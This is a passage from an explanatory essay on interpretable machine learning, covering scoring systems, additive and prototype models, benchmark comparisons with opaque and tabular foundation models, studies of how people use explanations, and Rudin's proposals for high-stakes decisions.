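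Correlated inputs cause a different problem. Ustun and Rudin note that redundant inputs produce several equally good scores, and the software may return an arbitrary one. In the loan example, a score can use the debt adviser visit in place of the missed payment and the high debt. That score uses one fewer input, so its size penalty is smaller. In its letter, the bank would then truthfully tell an applicant that seeing an adviser counted against her. The bank can see this in the score before it refuses anyone, and forbid that input. RiskSLIM accepts such constraints, and others like "use at most three age thresholds".

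### One curve for each input

Points are crude for an input like income, whose effect may rise, flatten and fall. An additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the heights:

s = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each fᵢ is the curve for one input, and each fᵢⱼ is a two-way table for a pair of inputs that interact. For a yes-or-no outcome, s is converted to a risk the same way a point score is.

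*Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje, 2026) explains how the most popular version, the explainable boosting machine, finds these curves. The machine starts by predicting the same value for every case. It then fits a tiny tree to the remaining errors using only the first input, adds 1% of that tree's output to the model, and does the same with each of the other inputs in turn, for up to 5,000 rounds. Because each tree uses a single input, all the trees for that input add up to one curve. Gradient boosting with ordinary trees mixes the inputs within each tree, so the trees can't be added up into one readable curve per input.

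The software then looks for pairs of inputs that explain the remaining errors. According to *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025), it chooses how many pairs to keep by cross-validation, which means testing on data held back from the fitting. It adds interactions among three or more inputs only if the user asks for them.

The loan formula fits this form exactly. To keep the arithmetic simple, the table adds risks directly and counts all eight cases equally.

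| Part of the model | Applicant with all three problems | Person with only a missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| Missed payment | +0.075 | +0.075 |
| Debt | +0.075 | −0.075 |
| Time at address | +0.100 | −0.100 |
| Payment and debt together | +0.075 | −0.075 |
| Predicted risk | 0.60 | 0.10 |

Without the interaction, the applicant's risk would be 0.525, the same error that LIME's equally weighted surrogate made. In the second column, the missed payment seems to add 0.075 to the applicant's risk, although the model gives them the same 0.10 with or without it. Readers can see this only if they include the interaction, so a letter that reports only the single curves would be misleading.

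How an effect is split between the curves and the interaction is partly a convention. The software shifts every part to average zero over the training data, because otherwise a constant could be moved from one part to another without changing any prediction. This still allows more than one split, since an interaction term of 0.30·A·B − 0.075 also averages zero and, with flat curves for payment and debt, gives the same eight risks. The table shows the split from fitting the curves first.

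Additive models also divide an effect among correlated inputs. If the bank recorded the short stay twice under different names, the rounds of fitting would split its contribution of 0.10 into about 0.05 for each copy. The applicant's risk would not change, but a letter that lists the largest contributions first would put the payment and the debt above her address history.

### Correcting a curve

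A curve that is easy to read can still misrepresent the real relationship, and an expert can sometimes spot the error. Hsiao and colleagues predicted where the ground slid sideways in the 2011 Christchurch earthquake, using 7,291 sites and five inputs. Groundwater near the surface makes such slides more likely, but the fitted curve lowered the predicted risk where the water was less than 0.7 metres down. Only 21 sites in the training data had water that shallow, and the ground had slid at two of them. Hsiao and colleagues suspect that something missing from the data, such as soil type, had protected the others.

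They replaced the implausible parts of the curves with ones that followed the physics, which lowered accuracy by 4–5%. The loss is not surprising, since the odd curve fit the recorded sites. Whether the edited model predicts better in the next earthquake depends on whether those 21 sites were unusual. Measuring the soil would be a more direct remedy.

Experts can make such edits without programming. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) presents GAM Changer, a tool that lets them drag parts of a curve up or down on screen. Its safeguards against harmful edits, described in *GAM Changer* (2021), include continuous feedback and the ability to undo every change. The 2021 paper also calls for research on how to audit edited models. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) proposes fitting the most accurate model first and then removing or adding whole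 terms on expert advice. A lender that used either approach would need to keep a record of the changes, because an edited model reflects somebody's judgement as well as the data.

### Networks that compare parts of an image

Short rules and single curves don't work for photographs, because no individual pixel means anything. Rudin starts from how experts explain a picture, by pointing to parts of it and saying what those parts resemble. A prototype network predicts the same way. During training, it picks out parts of the training pictures as prototypes for each class, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow. Given a new picture, it finds the part most similar to each prototype, multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results for each class.

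Suppose a bird's head and throat score 5 and 3 for similarity to the clay-colored sparrow's prototypes, and 4 and 2 for similarity to another sparrow's. If all the weights are 1, the totals are 8 and 6, and the network predicts "clay-colored sparrow". The network uses these comparisons to calculate its prediction, whereas a saliency map is computed afterward.

The network's comparisons may still mean something different from what a person assumes. The network turns each part of a picture into a list of numbers and measures how close two lists are. Training rewards lists that separate the species, whether or not they match human ideas of resemblance. Two heads may be close because both photographs are blurred, or because the same kind of branch is behind them. Even Rudin, in a caption, writes only that one prototype "seems to be comparing" the bird's head. One can test whether the network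 is comparing heads by changing the blur or the background while leaving the head alone. If the similarity falls sharply, "this head looks like that head" is a poor description of what the network measured.

### Networks that name what they see

A concept-based network puts named concepts between the picture and the prediction. The first stage estimates whether each concept is present, and the second stage sees only those estimates. Imagine a chest X-ray model with two concepts and the score

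s = −3 + 4 × (fluid around the lung) + 2 × (enlarged heart)

If the first stage outputs 0.9 for fluid and 0.2 for an enlarged heart, s is 1.0 and the predicted risk of disease is 73%. A doctor who sees no fluid can set that concept to 0, which lowers the predicted risk to 7%. Nobody can correct an ordinary image network this way, because its internal numbers have no names.

But the number called "fluid" may carry other information. Rudin reports that one team's network had picked up on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which described the machine, not the patient. A concept network's score for fluid could depend on the same shortcut. Suppose the network outputs 0.95 when the word appears and 0.85 when it doesn't, though the fluid is equally visible. The predicted risk is then 77% with the word and 69% without it, but the explanation mentions only fluid. Training both stages together encourages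 such leakage, since the first stage can improve the final prediction by passing on any useful information.

One check is to round every concept to 0 or 1 and see whether accuracy falls. If it does, the fractions affected the predictions, though they might have expressed real uncertainty. Erasing the word "portable" from the picture and rerunning the first stage tests for a shortcut more directly, but only one that somebody already suspects. Builders can also train the second stage on doctors' own yes-or-no labels, so that it never learns to exploit small differences between fractions. Even then, the first stage could still estimate "fluid" partly from the wrong part of the picture.

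## Measuring how much accuracy a readable model costs

DARPA announced its explainability programme with a graph in which accuracy falls as models become easier to explain. Rudin points out that the graph has no numbers on its axes and isn't based on data. She calls it a myth that there is necessarily a trade-off, at least when the inputs are meaningful facts such as age or income. Researchers have since tested this on a lot of data, and the results depend on the kind of data and, since 2025, on which opaque models are compared.

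### What makes a comparison fair

Both models should learn from the same cases and inputs and get the same amount of tuning, which means trying many settings and keeping those that do best on held-back data. In *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 51 datasets, the explainable boosting machine (the additive model with one curve per input) was almost exactly level with LightGBM, a popular gradient-boosting library, when both used default settings. After tuning, which selected and combined the best of about 200 settings for each, LightGBM was clearly ahead. Skipping the tuning can therefore make it look as if choosing a readable model sacrifices no accuracy.

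The test needs enough cases, all of them new to both models. A model that gets 65% of 1,000 test cases right has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 62% to 68%, so a two-point lead on a test that size could easily be luck. Comparing the models case by case is more sensitive, because both are tested on the same hard cases. It also helps to repeat the test on different splits of the data into training and test sets. Erickson and colleagues used 30 splits for small datasets and nine for larger ones.

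A gap in accuracy then has to be measured by the decisions it changes, which depend on where the bank sets its threshold. Suppose the loan formula gives borrowers' true risks, and the bank replaces it with LIME's equally weighted surrogate, 0.025 + 0.15·A + 0.15·B + 0.20·C. If the bank refuses loans at a risk of 0.50, all eight decisions stay the same. If it refuses them at 0.35, three of the eight change. The bank would then accept people with a missed payment, high debt and a long stay at their address, whose true risk is 0.40, and refuse people with a short stay and only one of the other two problems, whose true risk is 0.30.

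### COMPAS against much simpler models

According to Rudin, the three-rule list from CORELS has error rates similar to those of COMPAS on the Broward County data. *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) found that a linear model with two inputs, age and number of previous convictions, was nearly equivalent to COMPAS, which has 137 inputs.

They also found that COMPAS was no more accurate than people with little or no criminal justice expertise. According to *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, 400 people recruited online each read 50 short descriptions of real defendants and predicted who would reoffend within two years. The participants were right 62% of the time, and COMPAS was right 65% of the time. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, several of them from the administrative office of the US courts, published a reply disputing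 the study's conclusions. This section, though, is about whether two inputs can predict as accurately as 137, which is a separate question from how well people predict.

Matching COMPAS is a fairly easy test. Experts designed COMPAS by hand from surveys, so a more powerful opaque model might have done better. Rudin's stronger evidence is that standard machine learning methods and readable ones seem about equally accurate at predicting recidivism, across many definitions of recidivism and types of crime.

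A short model is also less exposed to data-entry errors, an advantage that a test on clean data won't show. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error, compared with about 2% of forms with two entries.

### Credit and other tables

In 2018 FICO asked competing teams to train an opaque model on about 10,000 home-equity credit applications and then explain it. Rudin's team entered a readable additive model instead. In a 2019 essay about the competition, *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?*, Rudin and Radin report that deep neural networks and classical linear models differed in accuracy by less than 1%, which was within the margin of error.

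That result covers one dataset and comes from a team with a stake in it. The per-dataset results from Erickson and colleagues are a broader check. For yes-or-no outcomes they use AUC, which in lending is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The table compares tuned and combined versions of each method, and the last column gives the best single method of that kind.

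| Task | Measure | Linear model | Additive model | LightGBM | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-card default | AUC, higher is better | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.785 | 0.788 |
| German credit applications | AUC | 0.780 | 0.787 | 0.796 | 0.796 |
| Customers leaving | AUC | 0.816 | 0.924 | 0.920 | 0.931 |
| Airline passenger satisfaction | AUC | 0.965 | 0.986 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Concrete strength | Error, lower is better | 8.150 | 4.371 | 4.212 | 4.118 |
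| Noise from an aircraft wing section | Error | 4.743 | 1.935 | 1.451 | 1.074 |

On credit-card default, the additive model scores almost as high as LightGBM. On the German credit data it scores 0.009 lower, but scores on that dataset vary by about 0.02 from one split to the next. Logistic regression does much worse on card default, so a lender that tried no other readable model would conclude that readability means giving up a lot of accuracy.

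On the wing data, by contrast, the additive model's error is a third larger than LightGBM's and 80% larger than the best method's. On airline satisfaction, the additive model puts nearly three times as many pairs of passengers in the wrong order (1.4% against 0.5%), although the AUC figures look close.

These results may slightly understate the accuracy lost by choosing a readable model. Every additive model in the benchmark is an average of at least eight fitted models, and the combined versions also average several settings. A bank that wants a single set of curves it can print and check may lose a little more accuracy.

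### What tabular foundation models changed

TabPFN is the best-known tabular foundation model. It is a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, and its developers train it in advance on a huge number of artificial tables. A bank would give it data on past borrowers, their outcomes, and a new applicant, and it would return a prediction without further training. The bank could not print a formula for the prediction, because it depends on the whole network and all the past borrowers.

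*TabPFN* (2025) reports that its model beat all previous methods "by a wide margin" on datasets of up to 10,000 cases. *TabTune* (2025) puts the typical gain over boosted trees at 2 to 4 percentage points of accuracy. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), foundation models had replaced boosted trees as the strongest predictors on standard small and medium-sized benchmarks by May 2026.

TabArena's public leaderboard allows a comparison over time. It rates methods by Elo, the system used for chess players. A method rated d points above another should beat it on this share of datasets:

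1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 400 points means winning about 91% of the time. The leaderboard also reports how much lower the best method's error is on each dataset, averaged over all datasets, which I call the shortfall in the table. The 2026 figures come from *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a report dated 31 October on another foundation model.

| Method | Elo, 2025 | Shortfall, 2025 | Elo, October 2026 | Shortfall, October 2026 |
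|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 919 | 30.6% | 988 | 33.8% |
| Additive model | 1,292 | 14.4% | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| LightGBM | 1,532 | 8.3% | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | | | 1,859 | 7.6% |
| Kumo-Tabular | | | 1,957 | 4.4% |

The gap between additive models and boosted trees has not widened. LightGBM was expected to beat the additive model on 80% of datasets in 2025 and 71% in 2026, though ratings also move when new methods join the leaderboard. The gap between additive models and the best opaque models has widened a lot. In 2025 the top-rated method, a neural network, was expected to beat the additive model on 83% of datasets. The figure for Kumo-Tabular, a foundation model, is 98%. Some of the increase may be luck, because the top score among 99 entries is more likely to be inflated by chance than the top score among the 44 in 2025. But boosted trees have also fallen behind the best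 models, so the widening gap is not limited to readable models.

An Elo rating depends on how often a method wins, regardless of the margin. A method that always won by 0.001 would have the same rating as one that always won by 0.1, so a lender can't infer from the 98% how many of its own decisions would improve.

A foundation model can be more accurate than a readable model even when the real pattern is simple, because it can be better at estimating that pattern from limited data. *TabPFN* found that its foundation model sometimes beat the lasso, a simple linear method, even on data that met the lasso's assumptions. A foundation model's lead therefore doesn't prove that the real pattern is too complicated to read.

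TabArena splits its data at random, whereas a lender trains a model on past borrowers and applies it to later ones. BeyondArena, a newer benchmark of 142 datasets, includes splits by time and by group. Its classification results in Cheng and colleagues' report include tuned logistic regression but no additive model. CatBoost, another boosting library, is expected to beat logistic regression on 78% of datasets. The equivalent figure on TabArena is about 91%. But the datasets differ and TabArena's figure also covers predictions of quantities, so the change in splitting may explain little of the difference.

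### Images and text

Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision, but says that designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. The prototype network's results come close to supporting her. On photographs of 200 bird species, *This Looks Like That* (2019) reported that switching to prototypes lowered accuracy by up to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the underlying network. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) found a loss of roughly two points on the same birds and none on grading arthritis from knee X-rays.

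Those comparisons used the same underlying network with and without the constraint, which isolates the constraint's effect on accuracy. They are also several years old, and image models have improved a great deal since then, so they are weak evidence about how a prototype or concept network would compare with the best unconstrained model today. Both kinds of network are harder to read than a short rule list.

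The simplest readable model for text gives each word a score and adds up the scores. It treats "paid, not late" and "late, not paid" identically because they contain the same words. It can do well at sorting messages by topic, but it will fail wherever word order changes the answer.

### Why an accurate simple model often exists

Sets of almost equally good models, like the trees that PRAXIS lists, are common. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turned it into an argument for looking for simple models. They define the Rashomon set as

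{ f in F : L(f) ≤ L(best) + θ }

F is the collection of models under consideration, L is the average error on the training data, and θ is the acceptable extra error. The Rashomon ratio is the share of F in the Rashomon set.

The loan table has eight rows, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for whom to refuse. If θ allows one wrong row in eight, the Rashomon set contains nine of them: the bank's actual rule and the eight rules that differ from it in one row. The ratio is 9/256, or 3.5%. Three of the nine use only two inputs, such as "refuse anyone with a recent missed payment and high debt". The set also contains "lend to everyone", which is the simplest rule of all but useless to the bank.

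If good models are common among the complicated ones, a collection of simple models scattered among them is likely to include a good one. Suppose the k simple models were a random sample of the complicated ones, and R is the Rashomon ratio. The chance that at least one simple model is in the set is then about

1 − (1 − R)ᵏ

Semenova and colleagues calculate that if 1% of 100,000 complicated models are nearly as good as the best, 526 simple models are enough for their accuracy guarantee to hold with 99% probability. If only 0.1% are, the guarantee requires 5,156 simple models.

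Real ratios are far below 1%. In their experiments with decision trees up to seven questions deep, even the large ratios were around 10⁻³⁷ percent, so a random sample would need more than 10³⁹ simple models to have a good chance of including one from the set. The calculation shows the logic, but it can't explain why simple models work on real data.

A second theorem replaces the random sampling with two conditions. Every good complicated model must have a simple model close to it, and a small change to a model must cause only a small change in its error. Some kinds of model are known to meet the first condition. For example, flat steps can approximate any smooth curve, but the approximation may need too many steps for a person to read. The guarantee that matters most, about accuracy on future cases, also depends on a Rashomon set that nobody can compute, because it is defined by data that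 don't exist yet.

The experiments are better evidence than the theorems. Semenova and colleagues ran five methods, from logistic regression to boosted trees, on 38 public datasets. Wherever the Rashomon ratio was large, all five performed within about 5 percentage points of one another, and the simpler ones also did well on new cases. Five points is a loose standard for high-stakes work, since it can mean 500 more errors in every 10,000 decisions. Where the ratio was small, the methods differed widely on only some of the datasets, so a small ratio is not a reason to give up on a simple model.

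Measuring the ratio takes a lot of computation. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends instead running several very different methods and checking whether they perform about equally well. If they do, searching for a readable model is probably worth the effort. The check is weaker if the methods have all found much the same model, so it helps to see whether their predictions differ on individual cases.

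Noise may explain why the ratio is often large in lending, medicine and criminal justice. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows that noisier data lead to larger Rashomon ratios through the way people train models. Whether a borrower defaults depends partly on events no application form records, such as a later illness. A complicated model will fit chance patterns in past cases, and an analyst who sees it fail on held-back data will switch to a simpler kind. This fits the table above, where additive models lost little accuracy on credit, which depends a lot on luck, and much more on wing noise, which follows closely from the physical measurements.

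The same paper gives a reason why noise tends to make the good models disagree more about individual cases. With noisy data, a bank therefore has more good models to choose from, including readable ones, but an applicant's result also depends more on which model the bank picks.

### Rudin's statement against the record

Rudin wrote in 2018 that she had not found a high-stakes application that needed a fully black-box model, despite working in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance. She was reporting her own experience and allowed that exceptions could exist. Her claim holds up well for recidivism. It also looks sound for consumer credit, although the datasets above predate the strongest foundation models and cover only a few lending problems.

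The general claim that readable models are just as accurate on tabular data no longer holds. They lost to boosted trees on many datasets even in 2025, and the best foundation models now beat them on nearly all of the benchmark. It is harder to say whether anyone needs the more accurate model. A gain of 0.004 in AUC on card default hardly makes an opaque model necessary, but a gain like the one on the wing data might if lives depended on the prediction.

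Rudin's best reply is that benchmarks leave out the main advantage of readable models, which is that reading them exposes errors in the data. Her most accurate models of New York's electrical grid were short ones that resulted from correcting such errors. Erickson and colleagues concede that better-prepared inputs could change their rankings. But a team can also give its corrected data to an opaque model, so a fair test would compare both kinds of model on that data.

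A bank can run that test itself. Rudin accepts using opaque models to find out what performance is achievable, and a foundation model makes this quick because it needs no training on the bank's data. If the readable model is much less accurate, the bank can examine the cases where the two models disagree to see whether the readable one is missing an input or interaction that could be added while keeping it readable.

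## Checking what people do with explanations and readable models

A bank that chooses a readable model usually expects its staff to catch the model's mistakes. For example, if the bank's software treats a blank moving date as a recent move, the loan formula overstates the risk of an applicant who left the date blank but has lived in the same house for thirty years. A loan officer can catch this by comparing the formula with the applicant's file, but she may not if she has fifty files to get through.

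Experiments on how people use explanations and readable models measure different outcomes. An officer may be able to predict the model's output for a new applicant without noticing when an output is wrong. Her final decisions may be no better than if she had seen only the model's recommendation.

### Understanding a model and still missing its mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four preregistered experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model. Some participants saw the model's coefficients and others saw only its output. The model used either two inputs or eight, but its predictions were the same for nearly every apartment, so differences in behaviour came from the display.

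People who saw the coefficients of the two-input model were much better at predicting its output. In the first experiment, the test statistics imply a lead of about 0.9 standard deviations over the other groups with a model. But they followed the model no more closely than people who saw the opaque eight-input version. They would have done better on ordinary apartments by following it more closely, because the model was more accurate than they were.

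The researchers also included apartments that the model priced badly wrong. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could see the coefficients corrected this price less than people who couldn't. The gap was about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and between 0.3 and 0.4 in the second and fourth. It was not significant in the third, where participants priced every apartment themselves before seeing the model.

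Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients overloaded people with information and drew their attention away from the apartment. In the fourth experiment, they warned some people that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Those people corrected the model's price more, and the clear model no longer put them at a significant disadvantage. This fits the overload theory, but a warning that names the problem would probably help whatever the cause.

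The participants were laypeople doing an unfamiliar task, so loan officers who use the same model every day might do better. The participants' results also don't show that the clear model helped the researchers, who could read its coefficient for bathrooms and so knew which apartments it would get wrong.

### Data scientists missed planted faults too

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested 11 data scientists at a large technology company. Each explored a model that predicted people's incomes, either a readable additive model shown as curves or a boosted-tree model explained with SHAP plots. They had planted several faults in the data. For example, the researchers had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, which made predicted income jump at 38.

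Four of the 11 participants noticed the problem with age, and only one noticed that the data listed federal employees under three different names. They found 2.5 of the six issues on average, yet rated their understanding of the charts 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw the jump at 38 and could not explain it, but still decided that it "makes sense".

A survey of 197 data scientists gave some support to readable models. Those who used the additive model read its charts more accurately, and with less mental effort, than SHAP users read theirs. For about half the participants, Kaur and colleagues scrambled the names of the inputs so that the least important ones appeared at the top. This lowered confidence in the model, and additive-model users became more sceptical than SHAP users. But scrambling did not significantly change how ready participants thought the model was for deployment, and about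 two-thirds of all participants rated it on the ready side of the scale.

### Trusting a model that people would reject if they read it

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built a bail model that used race and gender, which law students had said such a model should never use. They then showed 41 of the students either the model's actual rules or one of three explanations of it, and asked whether they trusted the model enough to deploy it.

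| What the students saw | Agreement with the model's outputs | Would deploy it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation using race, gender and court and jail history | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation using none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation using court and jail history, but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so the exact percentages mean little, but the difference between 9.1% and 88% is too large to be due to chance. The explanation in the last row had high fidelity because other inputs correlated with race and gender could replace them. Lakkaraju and Bastani had also told the students that the explanations showed only correlations, but this did not prevent them from being misled.

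An explanation can also point to a model's fault and still not help. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. Without a model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. A standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with heatmaps showing which parts of the chest X-ray it had used. Deliberately biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them. The 2.3-point difference was not significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heatmaps may have reduced the harm somewhat, but they did not undo it.

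One biased model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density. To catch the fault, a clinician had to notice that the highlighted area was bone, realise that bone density indicates age, and conclude that the model was using age as a shortcut. A written explanation such as "this prediction is based mainly on the patient's age" might have worked better, but the study didn't test one.

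These results complicate both sides of the argument over opaque models. The bail study supports Rudin, because people rejected the model when they read it but trusted it when given a plausible but unfaithful explanation. But the people pricing apartments could read their model and still followed it when it was wrong. The reason may be that its fault was harder to see. Anyone reading the bail rules could see the word "race", whereas a price per bathroom looks reasonable until an apartment has three bathrooms and one bedroom. Reading a model once before deployment can catch the first kind of fault, but catching the second requires attention to every case.

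### Do explanations improve decisions?

A fair test of explanations compares people who see a recommendation and an explanation with people who see only the recommendation. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) points out that much of the earlier work reporting gains from explanations used AI systems far more accurate than people. With such systems, anything that makes people agree with the system more often will raise their accuracy.

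*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles. People given recommendations with explanations performed 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no support, but only 0.09 better than people given recommendations alone. If performance follows a bell curve, a difference of 0.09 means that a random person with explanations would outperform a random person with only recommendations about 52.5% of the time. The gain from adding explanations was 0.05 and not significant in studies with a low risk of bias, and 0.28 in those with a high risk. The kind of explanation made no significant difference. The estimate for counterfactuals was −0.02, with an interval from −0.26 to 0.21, so they could be mildly helpful or mildly harmful.

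An average effect near zero can combine benefits when the model is right with harm when it is wrong. Explanations do not always fail as they did in the biased-model study. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, found that explanations often raised clinicians' trust in effective systems and lowered it in error-prone ones, though they occasionally made wrong advice more persuasive. Another review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, cites a study in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones.

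Responses also vary from person to person. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) had ten clinicians estimate fetal age from ultrasound images, with and without help from a prototype network, a model that compares each image with its training images. The clinicians' average error was 23.5 days on their own and 15.7 days when they saw the model's estimate. Adding explanations reduced it to 14.3 days, which was not a significant improvement, and some clinicians did worse with the explanations than without them. Nothing the researchers knew about the clinicians beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who would benefit.

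The model's average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better on average to accept its estimates. Nicolson and colleagues define over-reliance as relying on the model when one's own estimate was better, and under-reliance as not relying on it when the model's estimate was better. With explanations, under-reliance was more than twice as common. A bank that worries only about staff trusting the model too much could easily miss under-reliance.

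### Why people miss errors, and what has helped

People may accept a wrong recommendation simply because it came from a computer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, so expertise reduced the effect but did not prevent it.

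Lack of time is a likely cause too, though the evidence is weaker. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* links over-reliance in a few studies to time pressure and to explanations that people found highly reassuring. In the ultrasound study, clinicians spent an average of 17.2 seconds on an image without explanations and 19.6 seconds with them, which is little extra time to study a set of comparison images and heatmaps.

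Feedback may help people learn when to trust a model. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 studies in an earlier review, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). They compared each human–AI pair with whichever of the two did better alone. When people got explanations but were not told the right answers, the pairs did 0.31 standard deviations worse. When people got both explanations and the right answers, the pairs did 0.30 standard deviations better, but the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48.

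Only ten of the 74 studies included any feedback, and none assigned it at random, so something else about those studies could explain the difference. Feedback is also hard to provide in lending, because a default may take years and the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The bank could train staff on old loans with known outcomes, but they would mostly see the model's mistakes in accepting people.

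Warnings have better experimental support. Besides the message about unusual apartments, a general caution may help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* tested 175 students on an invented diagnostic task and found that warning them about AI mistakes made them less likely to adopt the AI's bias. Letting people question an explanation is promising but barely tested. When Lakkaraju and Bastani let six more law students ask how the bail model treated different races and genders, only one trusted the model.

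No single display is likely to suit everyone. Cau and Spano (2025) found that when the AI was wrong and had low confidence, explanations reduced over-reliance among people with a low "need for cognition" (roughly, how much someone enjoys hard thinking) but increased it among people with a high one. A bank therefore needs to test its display on its own staff.

### Planting errors before the system goes live

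A bank can run this test on closed cases, so that the planted errors harm nobody. A simple version has five steps.

1. Choose 40 past applications for which the bank can establish the right recommendation, and plant errors in eight of them.
2. Randomly assign loan officers to see the recommendation alone or the recommendation with its explanation. If the model is readable, add a third group that also sees the formula.
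3. Start with about ten correct recommendations, so that officers form a normal working impression of the system.
4. Mix the planted errors in with the other cases and keep the usual time limits.
5. Record every final decision, and tell the officers about the errors afterwards.

In the loan example, the blank moving date makes a good planted error. An applicant with a missed payment, high debt and thirty years at her address should have a risk of 0.40 and get the loan. Because the date is blank, the software records a short stay, so her risk becomes 0.60 and the model recommends refusal. For half the planted errors, the explanation should list the short stay, which an officer can check against the file. For the other half, it should list only the missed payment and the debt. If officers catch the error equally often in both halves, the explanations are probably not helping them find it.

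The bank can also attach wrong reasons to correct recommendations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, a 2026 study, did this by shuffling the contributions among the inputs in ten cases without telling the doctors. If officers are just as confident with shuffled reasons as with real ones, they are probably not reading the reasons closely.

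*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision. This record shows how often clinicians abandon a correct answer after seeing the AI's result. But the third apartment experiment suggests that asking for a decision first can make people more careful. The bank should ask for an initial decision in the test only if officers will also have to make one in their daily work. Otherwise, it can get unaided decisions from a separate group.

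Overall accuracy is not enough to judge the result. Suppose the average officer in each group performs as follows.

| | Recommendation alone | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught, out of 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Correct recommendations overruled, out of 32 | 3 | 0 |
| Right final decisions, out of 40 | 32 | 34 |

The explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 85% because officers overrule fewer correct recommendations, but they also catch fewer wrong ones. If the bank employs officers mainly to catch errors, the explanation has weakened that safeguard. Before the test, the bank should decide how many errors officers must catch and how many correct recommendations they may overrule.

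To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of errors caught from 40% to 60%, each group must make about 95 independent judgements of planted errors. One officer's judgements tend to be similar, however. If each officer judges eight planted errors and the correlation between those judgements is 0.2, the eight count as only about 3.3 independent ones, so each group needs about 29 officers, which may be more than a bank expects. A smaller lender could show every officer both displays, on different cases and in random order, and compare each officer's results with the two displays.

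Eight errors in 40 cases is probably far above the real rate, and officers who keep finding mistakes will start looking for them. They may be less alert in daily work, so a bank whose officers barely pass the test should assume they will catch fewer errors once the system is live.

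## Should high-stakes decisions be limited to models that can be read?

Rudin makes two policy proposals, both milder than a ban on opaque models. The first would bar anyone from deploying an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable one exists "with the same level of performance". The second would require an organisation that introduces an opaque model to report how accurate readable methods are, but would still let it use the opaque model.

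Rudin doesn't ask for a flat ban, which would forbid opaque models even where no readable model performs nearly as well. She expects her proposed mandate to rule out commercial recidivism scores and possibly credit scores, and warns that applying it too broadly could drive companies away from work that benefits society.

### What counts as the same performance

The mandate's effect depends on how large a difference in performance the regulator will ignore. On the credit-card default data, the best opaque model's AUC was only 0.004 higher than the additive model's. A bank could keep the opaque model if "the same" means no worse at all, but would have to switch if the regulator ignored differences under 0.005. The best opaque models now beat readable ones on nearly all of the main tabular benchmark, so a mandate with no margin would rarely apply. But setting a margin requires deciding how much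 accuracy to give up for readability, a decision Rudin's wording seems to avoid.

Rudin makes the organisation responsible for looking for a readable model, and suggests that selling an opaque model when an equally accurate readable one exists could count as false advertising. But a company that wants to keep its opaque model has a reason not to search thoroughly. On the card data, for example, it could try only logistic regression and truthfully report a large gap in accuracy.

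The reporting duty has the same weakness. Rudin thinks the risk of criticism would make organisations careful. That is plausible where outsiders have the data, as they do for Broward County, but outsiders can't repeat a test on a lender's private records. A regulator could address this by giving an independent team access to those records.

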